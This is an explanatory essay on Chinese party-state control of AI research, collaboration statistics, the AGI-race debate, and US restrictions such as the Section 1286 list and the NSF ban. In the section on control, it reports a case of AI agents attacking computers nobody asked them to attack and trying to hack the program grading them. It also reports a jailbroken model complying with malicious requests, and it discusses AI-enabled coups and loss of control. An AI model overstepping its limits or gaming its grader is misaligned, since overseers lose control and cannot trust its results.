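# Chinese state control over AI research, and the debate over foreign researchers who work with China

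## How AI research in China is organised and how foreigners take part

China and the United States produce more artificial intelligence research than any other countries, and each is the other's main foreign partner. Chinese universities, laboratories and companies recruit researchers from abroad and work with them on joint projects and papers. A researcher from a democracy who gets such an offer has to find out who funds the institution, who has authority over it and what they might do with the results before deciding whether to accept. *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, a working paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes how researchers, universities and companies shaped these ties on their own for most of two decades. Governments began to examine the ties in the late 2010s, as Chinese AI grew stronger and evidence mounted that the authorities were using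 it for mass surveillance, above all of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the region of Xinjiang.

Chinese institutions ultimately answer to the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it runs. The two are treated as one because the party chooses senior officials and sets the policies that ministries carry out. Inside an organisation, the party works through a party committee, a group of members led by a secretary who answers to the party body above. In a public university, the committee outranks the president, who by law runs teaching, research and administration under its leadership. The committee also decides on senior appointments and the university's general direction. Private companies must let party members organise on the premises, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, but a branch in a private firm has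 no general legal power over management. How often any of these bodies interferes in research projects is disputed.

### Who runs and pays for the laboratories

Universities and public institutes are still the backbone of AI research in mainland China, while leading companies and a newer type of laboratory have concentrated influence, according to an index report summarised by the Chinese business outlet Caixin in *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). The Ministry of Education oversees Tsinghua University and Peking University, and provincial governments oversee most other universities. Seven universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", answer instead to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *AI entanglements*, a study of AI ties between Europe and China by the Berlin think tank MERICS, explains that these nominally civilian schools supply the armed forces and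 the arms industry with much of their research and personnel. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the military.

The state provides much of the money for university research. MERICS collected 36,951 English-language AI papers that authors in Europe and China wrote together between 2017 and 2022. About half disclosed a funder, and 80 per cent of those had Chinese funding. Government programmes accounted for 60 per cent of the funding disclosed. The National Key R&D Programs, which direct grants towards national priorities, appeared on 1,823 papers, and a defence research programme appeared on seven. Government grants are therefore normal in Chinese academic work, and a prospective partner can learn little from one about what a project is for.

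State laboratories overlap with the universities. The largest employer is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of more than a hundred institutes under the central government. Its Institute of Automation in Beijing works on image recognition and brain-inspired computing, and has worked extensively with the police. The government also gives the title of "key laboratory", and funding, to groups inside universities, academy institutes and companies, so a foreign visitor to a university may work in a state laboratory there.

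Because of such connections, the debate constantly refers to military-civil fusion and dual-use research. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian bodies and the armed forces. Dual-use research has both civilian and military or policing uses, and in AI it is hard to separate from other research. MERICS gives the example of computer vision methods that can speed up the diagnosis of cancerous cells and can also pick out the facial features of an ethnic group.

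City governments back a newer kind of institute. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory followed in 2020. Such institutes have more freedom than universities over pay and hiring, which helps them recruit from abroad, but they depend on officials for money and premises. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is named after artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University trace the popularity of the English term to Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who later spent years in China, and the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, to Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang. Some who use these terms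 expect AGI to lead to a singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and improves itself, making change too fast to foresee.

Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek pay for research out of revenue and investors' money. The state is mainly their regulator, and sometimes a shareholder or customer. These companies matter more than their share of papers suggests, because companies now build nearly all the strongest systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released worldwide in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Alibaba produced eleven, behind only OpenAI and Google. An engineer at Alibaba is therefore much closer to the most advanced work than an academic visitor to Tsinghua.

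The last kind of institution is the foreign-owned research centre. Microsoft opened its Beijing laboratory in 1998, which a guest on the policy podcast ChinaTalk described as one of the first big interactions between the United States and China in AI. The parent company pays the salaries and sets the agenda, while the laboratory operates under Chinese law and recruits mostly Chinese staff. In 2015 four researchers there published ResNet, a method that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites a count by the journal *Nature* in which ResNet is the most cited paper of this century. Its first author, Kaiming He, now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. It is hard to say which country gained from the other, because an American company funded the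 work, Chinese researchers did it in Beijing, and the whole field adopted it.

### What passes between the parties

Taking a job is the deepest form of involvement. An employee brings tacit knowledge that colleagues share but published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, how to keep a long training run stable, and whom to hire. The employer usually owns the results, and the employee comes under Chinese law, including its rules on secrecy and on leaving the country. Few Westerners have taken such jobs. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For every person with an American first degree working in China, it found 30 with a Chinese first degree working in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Beijing would like to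 lower the ratio further, and The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants.

Most people who move already have ties to the country they move to. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, an analysis of more than 350,000 AI scientists, found that the vast majority of those moving between the two countries, in either direction, had Asian ancestry, and that they kept working with colleagues in the country they had left. A rule about "foreign researchers" therefore heavily affects people with family or student ties to China.

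In a joint institute, two organisations share staff, students and money under a formal agreement. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the French computing institute Inria founded an early one in this field, LIAMA, in 1997. It openly aimed to help China, partly by encouraging Chinese scientists to publish abroad. At its peak it connected 18 laboratories in the two countries, and the Chinese side says a major atlas of the human brain originated there. MERICS found no reported activity after 2019. By then the Institute of Automation had a worldwide reputation of its own, and its work with the police had made joint projects on biometric recognition hard to defend in Europe.

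Researchers can co-author papers without a formal agreement. Two people who met in graduate school can share code, data and drafts by email, and most of the European-Chinese papers in the MERICS collection came about without a formal partnership between institutions. Anyone can read the finished paper, so the partner's private advantage comes from what the co-authors share while writing it. That advantage may be trivial or considerable, and counting papers does not show which.

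Foreign companies' laboratories in China pass on knowledge mainly through their staff, who learn the parent company's methods and may later join or start a Chinese rival. The parent company gets access to Chinese engineers and customers. Siemens chose Beijing in 2019 for its first AI laboratory outside Germany, citing local talent and how quickly it could run trials there. Google and IBM have closed their AI laboratories in China. Huawei runs AI laboratories in Paris, London and Zurich, where European researchers can work for a Chinese company without moving to China.

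Conferences and peer review involve less private exchange than other forms of collaboration. A speaker presents work that will soon be public, and a reviewer reads a manuscript some months early and sends back criticism, usually without knowing who wrote it. Both still depend on Chinese participation. The Wire China reported in April 2026 that authors in China accounted for 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, published in 2025. If that many authors stopped submitting and reviewing papers, as some threatened to do that spring in a dispute over the NeurIPS conference, the remaining researchers would lose readers and referees.

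### How much collaboration there is

Authors in China and the United States published 64,325 AI papers together between 2010 and 2021, according to a database that MERICS cites. That was nearly three times the figure for Britain and the United States, the next most prolific pair. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), drawing on data from Georgetown University, gives a little over 46,000 for the past decade. The periods largely overlap, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the databases collect and class as AI. Both figures are reliable for little more than an order of magnitude.

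The growth slowed at the end of the 2010s. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the yearly output of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose only 2.1 per cent in the final year, the smallest increase of the period. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney says the Sino-American partnership in AI peaked in 2019, The Wire China reported. The underlying study, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers 1.4 million publications and describes a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 onwards, with one cluster of researchers around China and another around the United States. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* also puts the peak in 2019, but for critical technologies in general, and the United States remained China's largest partner.

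By another measure, China and the United States had been drifting apart for much longer. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) estimated how many joint papers countries would produce if they found partners at random, given each country's total number of collaborations and of partner countries. They then measured the gap between the actual and expected numbers in standard deviations. Between 2000 and 2021, as both countries collaborated more with the world, Chinese-American papers became more numerous but fell further and further short of the expected number.

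The reason for the decline is disputed. ASPI credits the research safeguards that democracies adopted in the late 2010s. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that the international share of Chinese papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 subject areas it could analyse, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and by 17.3 in psychology, a subject with little military relevance. It attributes much of the change to growth at home, since Chinese scientists now have far more colleagues in their own country to write with. Such growth is a good explanation for a falling share, but it cannot by itself explain a fall in the number of joint papers. If that number has dropped since 2019, politics, the pandemic or the shrinking flow of students must have played a part.

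China's share of the world's AI publications grew from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). At the most selective conferences, China is now level with the United States or ahead. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that China had become the largest contributor to that conference. At ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, the size of China's lead depends on how credit is divided, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). An analyst who gave every institution on a paper full credit, and looked only at the top 50 institutions, found a wide Chinese lead. The lead disappeared when the analyst split the credit for each paper among its institutions.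 The table shows these results alongside the Carnegie figures for where NeurIPS authors work and Stanford's count of notable models.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 papers, full credit to each institution, top 50 only | about 44% | about 32% |
| ICLR 2026 papers, credit split among institutions | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Workplace of NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Workplace of NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
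| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 30 | 50 |

### Where the disagreement lies

People who know all this still give very different advice to a researcher with an offer from China. Some fear most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI first and make its rule permanent, so they oppose anything that might speed up its progress. Others, many of them in the American government, worry about the Chinese military and want to cut research ties on national security grounds. Human rights advocates object mainly to working with laboratories that work with the police, and less to working with China as a whole. Researchers and companies that went to China defend their choice by pointing to what they could build there. Another group, which includes many who work on AI safety, wants scientific exchange to stay open because the dangers of AI cross borders. These camps differ partly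 in their values, which evidence won't settle, but they also disagree about four questions of fact: how far the party-state steers research, whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI, what China gets from foreign collaboration that it would not have had anyway, and what harm restrictions have done, and to whom.

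## The fear that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI first

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI worry mainly about what a one-party government could do with systems that do not exist yet. Ben Goertzel was already answering a version of this worry in 2009. It took hold in Washington in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. The commission asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the commission with a lasting influence on American policy and on who carried that policy out.

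In its full form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first owner of sufficiently advanced AI gains a lead that lasts.
2. The party-state could take control of any such system built in China.
3. AI frees a ruler from dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.
4. A Chinese lead could therefore make one party's rule permanent at home and extend its power abroad.

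Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its most dramatic form in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, returned to it in several essays in 2026. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank in Washington, gives the shortest version. In the memo *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, Sexton (2025) grants that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, is risky to build, but says that "letting China build it first is even riskier". He reasons that companies in China and elsewhere would fill the gap if American ones stopped.

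Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it stands to gain from the export controls that Amodei wants. It has also given up some business to support that position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said that the company refuses to serve firms with majority owners based in China, wherever those firms are located.

### How long a lead would last

In this debate, a first-mover advantage is a lead in AI that its holder can use to stay ahead of everyone else. The usual explanation is self-improvement. An AI system that can do AI research helps design its successor, which does the research better, so the developer that enters this loop first pulls further ahead with each generation. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls this a "runaway advantage" and wants to make sure that no authoritarian country enters the loop first. By September,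 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that the loop had started and that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

Georgetown analysts William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang connect this scenario with Chinese policy in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (2021). The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan sets out to "build for China a first-mover advantage in artificial intelligence development", which they think suggests a country using an early lead to get beyond its rivals' reach. But business people use "first-mover advantage" for the benefit of entering a market early, and we would need other evidence about Beijing's aims to tell which meaning the planners intended.

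Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would be worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more modern destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that with billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons, a lead of one to three years could open a gap that wide, perhaps even wide enough to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

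The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades matters in battle, but not that AI can compress decades of weapons development into a few years. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a better model does not supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained units that a drone force needs, and that "a lead in AI" means little until somebody specifies which capability is ahead, by how much and for how long.

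Two American law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, doubt that any lead would last, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) gives several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those leads rest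 on huge investment and tacit knowledge of manufacturing. They expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think a follower would catch up soon after its own AI began improving itself.

Their article appeared in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. That acceleration makes it harder to doubt that AI can speed up AI research, but it does not settle whether the gap between leader and follower grows, because a follower who enters the same loop some months later may get much the same boost.

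Anthropic answers that a lead depends on chips, which do not leak. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms sooner. Anthropic believes that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls.

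This is a decent argument that the United States could keep a lead, but a much weaker one that China could, since a country so short of chips would struggle to stay in first place. Aschenbrenner thought China could get round the shortage by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from American laboratories, whose security was poor. But theft can also close a Chinese lead, unless Chinese laboratories guard their secrets far better than American ones. The claim that China in particular would get a *lasting* lead is the least supported part of the argument.

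### Who would control a system built in China

Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the party's "jurisdiction and control". The argument holds even if the party does not run private companies from day to day, as long as the government could obtain a system once the stakes were high, by buying it or ordering the company to hand it over, and no independent court or legislature would block it. According to Anthropic, the armed forces have already bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

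Anthropic illustrates the danger with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had access to it first and could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

Critics mostly question whether *anybody* could control such a system, rather than disputing this premise. Amodei's September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Bauschard objects that Amodei nevertheless treats AI as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. Amodei partly answers this by saying that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their systems and,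 if they kept control, could dominate democracies by force. These two dangers of a Chinese lead are quite different. A system that its makers could not control would not keep the Communist Party in power, and it would be no less dangerous if they were American.

Racing makes a loss of control more likely. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race rewards speed over testing, gives companies an excuse to neglect safety, and pushes commanders to hand decisions to machines because machines are faster. Building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps".

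Aschenbrenner and Amodei accept much of this, and conclude that democracies need a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safe, and that a two-month lead would be too short for this. Anthropic also warns that companies in a close race would release models without proper tests, and it has little faith that Chinese developers would be cautious. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

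The dispute is therefore over how the country behind would react to a large lead. Bauschard thinks Beijing could conclude that it was running out of time to act. FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned in 2025 that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Amodei now proposes that American companies do this, though by no more than their lead over Chinese ones.

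Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry used that phrase to describe the proposal. The September essay had asked Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while refusing to sell it advanced chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, keeps both demands and welcomes a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. Combining the demands is awkward but not hopeless, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Washington kept advanced technology from Moscow.

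### Why AI could free a ruler from other people

Dictators need many people to obey them. Soldiers have to fire on crowds, officials have to draw up lists and pass on orders, and workers have to turn up, because a state soon runs out of money if nobody works. Each group can refuse, and regimes have fallen when enough people did.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei explain how AI could replace the first two groups. Aschenbrenner writes that a robotic army and police force would obey one leader perfectly, which would end coups and popular uprisings. Amodei notes that machines need not have the limits that human enforcers often have on how inhumane they will be. A powerful system could also read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. AI companions that people had used for years could persuade many of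 them to be loyal to the government.

The point about workers comes from Tom Davidson of the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy. In the notes to a podcast interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises his argument that industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, which helped democracies to flourish. AGI could reverse the trend. A government that drew its income from machines would lose little if its people went on strike, and would have less reason to educate or please them. The result would be lock-in, in which technology makes one party's rule so secure that it could last indefinitely.

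The closest evidence comes from Xinjiang, where security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications to repress people on a scale that, in Anthropic's judgement, human officers could not have managed alone. But the argument depends on machines replacing human enforcers, and in Xinjiang the software only extended the reach of the police. No government has yet tried to rule without human enforcers, so this premise remains a forecast. It is plausible, because it requires only that machines become able to do what guards, clerks and informers do now.

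It also applies to every government. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson and colleagues, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, and finds that this could happen even in established democracies. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Amodei's own list of dangerous actors puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second, other undemocratic states with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth. The June essay also suggests that courts should be able to switch off autonomous weapons and that American police should never use them. The news site The Decoder applies the point to Anthropic. The company's model Claude reaches classified government networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration agents use to track down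 migrants, so products meant to defend democracy could strengthen autocracy at home.

This objection undermines the idea that the world would be safe as long as China came second, but it does not refute the mechanism. The two cases still differ, because in a democracy somebody would first have to get past courts, elections and a divided government, obstacles that one party has already removed in China.

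### What the party could do with a lead

An authoritarian state does not need a lead in AI to make its rule at home permanent. Amodei concedes that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, and the world might settle into blocs like those in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If China reached the necessary level two years after the United States, it could do at home whatever it could have done by getting there first. An American lead would help Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to restrain Beijing. Amodei hopes for a coalition of democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that a closed coalition would struggle to win legitimacy or to verify what outsiders were doing, and that an engineered disease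 or a runaway AI system would not stop at its borders.

For power abroad, unlike power at home, a lead in AI matters, and so does the will to use it. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, and does not make a country a threat to others. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions, but points to its crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and its declared aim of taking Taiwan. This record shows a readiness to use force over territory that Beijing regards as Chinese, which is far short of world conquest. But the party can also extend its influence by milder means. Anthropic notes that Chinese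 surveillance exports already help other autocrats stifle dissent.

### Whether China would go on if others stopped

The argument that China will build AGI if the West does not is most influential as a reply to calls for a pause. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence, a contributor who signs as DMMF observed that people kept saying this but hardly anyone defended it. DMMF thought it far from obvious, because China lacked advanced chips and had little record of cutting-edge invention, and because powerful AI might threaten the ruling party's ideology.

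One participant, who had taught at a Chinese university, went further and argued that Chinese leaders seemed worried about global catastrophes, showed no general appetite for expansion, and might be better stewards of AI than the Americans. Another asked whether anybody in China could safely post the opposite claim on a Chinese forum. Someone who had spent almost a decade in China dismissed the official caution as sour grapes, since a country too far behind to do anything else gives up nothing by showing restraint. Another participant asked why Chinese leaders would feel threatened by an AGI that they controlled, when they already used AI to keep power.

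Both sides of that exchange assumed that China was well behind, which now looks out of date, since Anthropic puts the American lead at several months or more. The sceptical replies hold up better. A government's caution while it is behind reveals little about how it would behave if it were ahead, and a government can be very careful about losing control of AI precisely because it intends to keep control of everything else. Chinese caution, if it is real, therefore makes an accident less likely but does little to prevent lock-in.

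The journalist Garrison Lovely has argued that American hawks are creating the race they warn of. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China published a 793-page report recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which Lovely published in Obsolete the same day, reports that the document mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when urging the United States to build it, and offers no evidence that China is racing to do so. Lovely compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

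Lovely does not claim that China is *not* racing. A thin report is evidence about the commission, not about Beijing's intentions. The essay's lasting contribution may be a comment that Lovely reprinted from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asked what the United States should do with its lead if it wins by a year and the victory shocks China into an all-out effort of its own. It could launch cyberattacks on Chinese laboratories, carry out air strikes or make a deal with Beijing, but Gwern doubted that those calling for a race had chosen any of these options.

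### What bears on one researcher's choice

Much of this is a matter for governments, since no individual decides how many chips China may buy, how far American companies slow down, or whether democracies form a coalition. Someone who finds the whole argument convincing has good reason to support export controls, but the argument may be little help in deciding whether to accept a post in Shanghai.

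The premise about state control is the one that prospective employees cannot leave for governments to consider, because anyone who helps build a powerful system in China has to assume that the party-state could take it over, whatever the employer intends. The premise about soldiers, officials and workers is relevant to choosing a research subject. Research on coordinating drones, identifying people or changing their opinions contributes directly to the tools that Amodei fears, while research on protein structures contributes only remotely, if at all.

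How much one person could add to a Chinese lead is harder to judge, but the people who fear that lead most put more weight on computing power than on talent. Chhabra told the Senate that chips and the tools to make them are the most significant factor that the United States can control. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. If so, one more good scientist changes little. The exception is someone with tacit knowledge from a leading laboratory, who might save a competitor months. Arbel and Tokson count the poaching of researchers among the main ways that advances in AI spread.

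If racing is dangerous, that concern also applies to jobs outside China. A researcher who turns down a job in Shanghai and goes to San Francisco to speed up work on the most advanced models avoids strengthening the party-state but still accelerates the race.

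## The national security case for cutting research ties

American government agencies fund research done partly by Chinese scientists, some of whom work at institutions that also serve the Chinese armed forces. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which the House set up in 2023 to examine competition with China, wants this funding to stop. Its chairman, the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, said in a statement released in October that "Americans' tax dollars should never subsidize China's military ambitions" (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The committee's case does not depend on assumptions about AGI or a lasting lead, because it concerns research that already exists.

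The committee is concerned about federally funded projects in which a scientist at an American university brings in a colleague from a Chinese one. It argues that the colleague picks up tacit knowledge as well as the published result, and that the Chinese authorities can demand that knowledge under the National Intelligence Law and other powers. Military-civil fusion then gives it a route to the armed forces, sometimes through a defence laboratory on the same campus. On this argument, the colleague need not be a spy, or even know where the work will end up. The committee therefore judges a partnership mainly by the Chinese institution involved, and gives much less weight to the subject of the project or the character of the people in it.

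In 1985, Ronald Reagan signed a directive that kept fundamental research free of restrictions unless the government classified it. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, still uses that definition in its grant rules, but it now restricts who may take part in the research.

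### What the committee counted

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report from September 2025, is the committee's most direct attempt to measure the problem. Its staff found more than 1,400 papers that appeared between June 2023 and June 2025, credited Pentagon funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. About 800 of these involved institutions that the committee counts as part of China's defence research and industrial base. The funding behind the papers came to more than $2.5 billion. In one of the committee's examples, researchers in Texas and Arizona studied decision-making under uncertainty with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense". The committee thought this work useful for electronic warfare.

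The count shows that such work was common and that it continued after the Pentagon began reviewing grant proposals for security risks in 2023. The rules then allowed most of it, and the count is not evidence that anyone broke them or that the Chinese military used any of the results. The $2.5 billion is a poor measure of what China received, because it is the value of the American awards, which also paid for much work that involved no Chinese scientists. The figure of 800 depends on which institutions are counted as part of China's "defence base", since many large technical universities there do some military research.

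The Select Committee on the CCP has had more visible success with joint institutes. It investigated them for two years with the House education committee, and several American universities withdrew from theirs during that time. The University of Michigan ended its long-standing institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2025, a few months after Moolenaar wrote urging it to do so.

### How an institution gets on the Section 1286 list

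The main American instrument is the Section 1286 list, named after a section of the defence act for 2019 that told the Pentagon to work with universities on protecting the research it funds. Congress later required the Pentagon to name the foreign institutions that put this research at risk. The legal ground for listing an institution is "problematic activity". According to HSToday's *Strengthening Efforts to Counter Unwanted Foreign Influence at Institutions of Higher Education*, the Pentagon explained the term, for an earlier version of the list, as behaviour that makes it more likely that somebody will misappropriate Pentagon-funded research, violate research integrity or let a foreign government interfere.

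Pentagon officials decide who meets that standard and update the list at least once a year. Outsiders can nominate institutions, as the committee does. The list, which the University of Southern California reproduces in its *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*, gives names, aliases and countries but no reasons for individual entries. A reader cannot tell whether a university was listed for something it did to an American project or for its ties to its own country's military.

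The early entries on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list were mostly service academies and defence laboratories, and civilian universities began to appear only in 2025, according to Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions risks. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* includes Chongqing University and Dalian University of Technology among the additions that June. Nazak Nikakhtar, a national security lawyer quoted in *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286* (2026), thinks the government usually handles a new power this way, starting with targets it can easily justify and learning from them how industry and the courts will react.

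On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon added 27 institutions to its blacklist, 14 of them Chinese, which brought the total to 130 in China, Russia and Iran. The additions included Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Shandong and Xidian universities and four institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) described this as an extension beyond institutions linked to the military. Kharon disagrees, saying that the three elite civilian universities it examined all have connections to military modernisation, in fields from hypersonic weapons to semiconductors. Both descriptions can be right, because a university can be civilian in its management and most of its teaching and still have a few laboratories that work for the armed forces.

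The list includes all of the "Seven Sons" and a Tsinghua University centre that studies security policy, but not Peking University or the rest of Tsinghua. It is less clear how much of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is covered, because the entry lists the academy "and select affiliates" and then names ten of them. The Institute of Automation in Beijing, which has long done work for the police, isn't among the ten.

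### What a listing does to a grant applicant

A listing works through the US grant system and has no direct force in China. Its consequences became more serious in three steps.

In the defence act for 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding universities' fundamental research in collaboration with listed institutions, and it extended the restrictions in the act for 2026, according to a summary of research security laws by the Association of American Universities (AAU). AAU also notes that the Pentagon has to notify any individual it suspects of knowingly dealing with a listed institution, and that the individual can appeal.

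In January 2026 the Pentagon then announced, in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*, that it would stop research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, carry out more spot checks and assess cases raised by congressional committees. In March it published a new decision matrix, a table that tells grant officers which foreign ties to forbid and which to manage. The old matrix relied on four government lists. The new one uses thirteen, according to Michigan State University's notice to staff, *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. They include the Treasury's SDN list, whose members Americans may not do business with, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. The extra lists matter for AI because many of the institutions concerned are not universities. The Beijing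 Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for instance, has been on the Entity List since March 2025.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American computer science, took the third step on 8 July. It had previously reviewed risky collaborations case by case and looked for ways to make them safer, but it decided that its existing policies could not deal with the risk. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reported that NSF would now refuse to fund any collaboration with restricted entities or their employees. The policy's appendix has twelve lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, which adds that NSF was following the Pentagon's approach.

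NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, and the University of South Alabama told its researchers that it was already being applied in some reviews. Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026) describes the policy as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. This is a fair description of where policy is heading, but it is too strong if taken literally, because the Section 1286 list still omitted Tsinghua and Peking University when the policy came out.

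### One professor and one co-author

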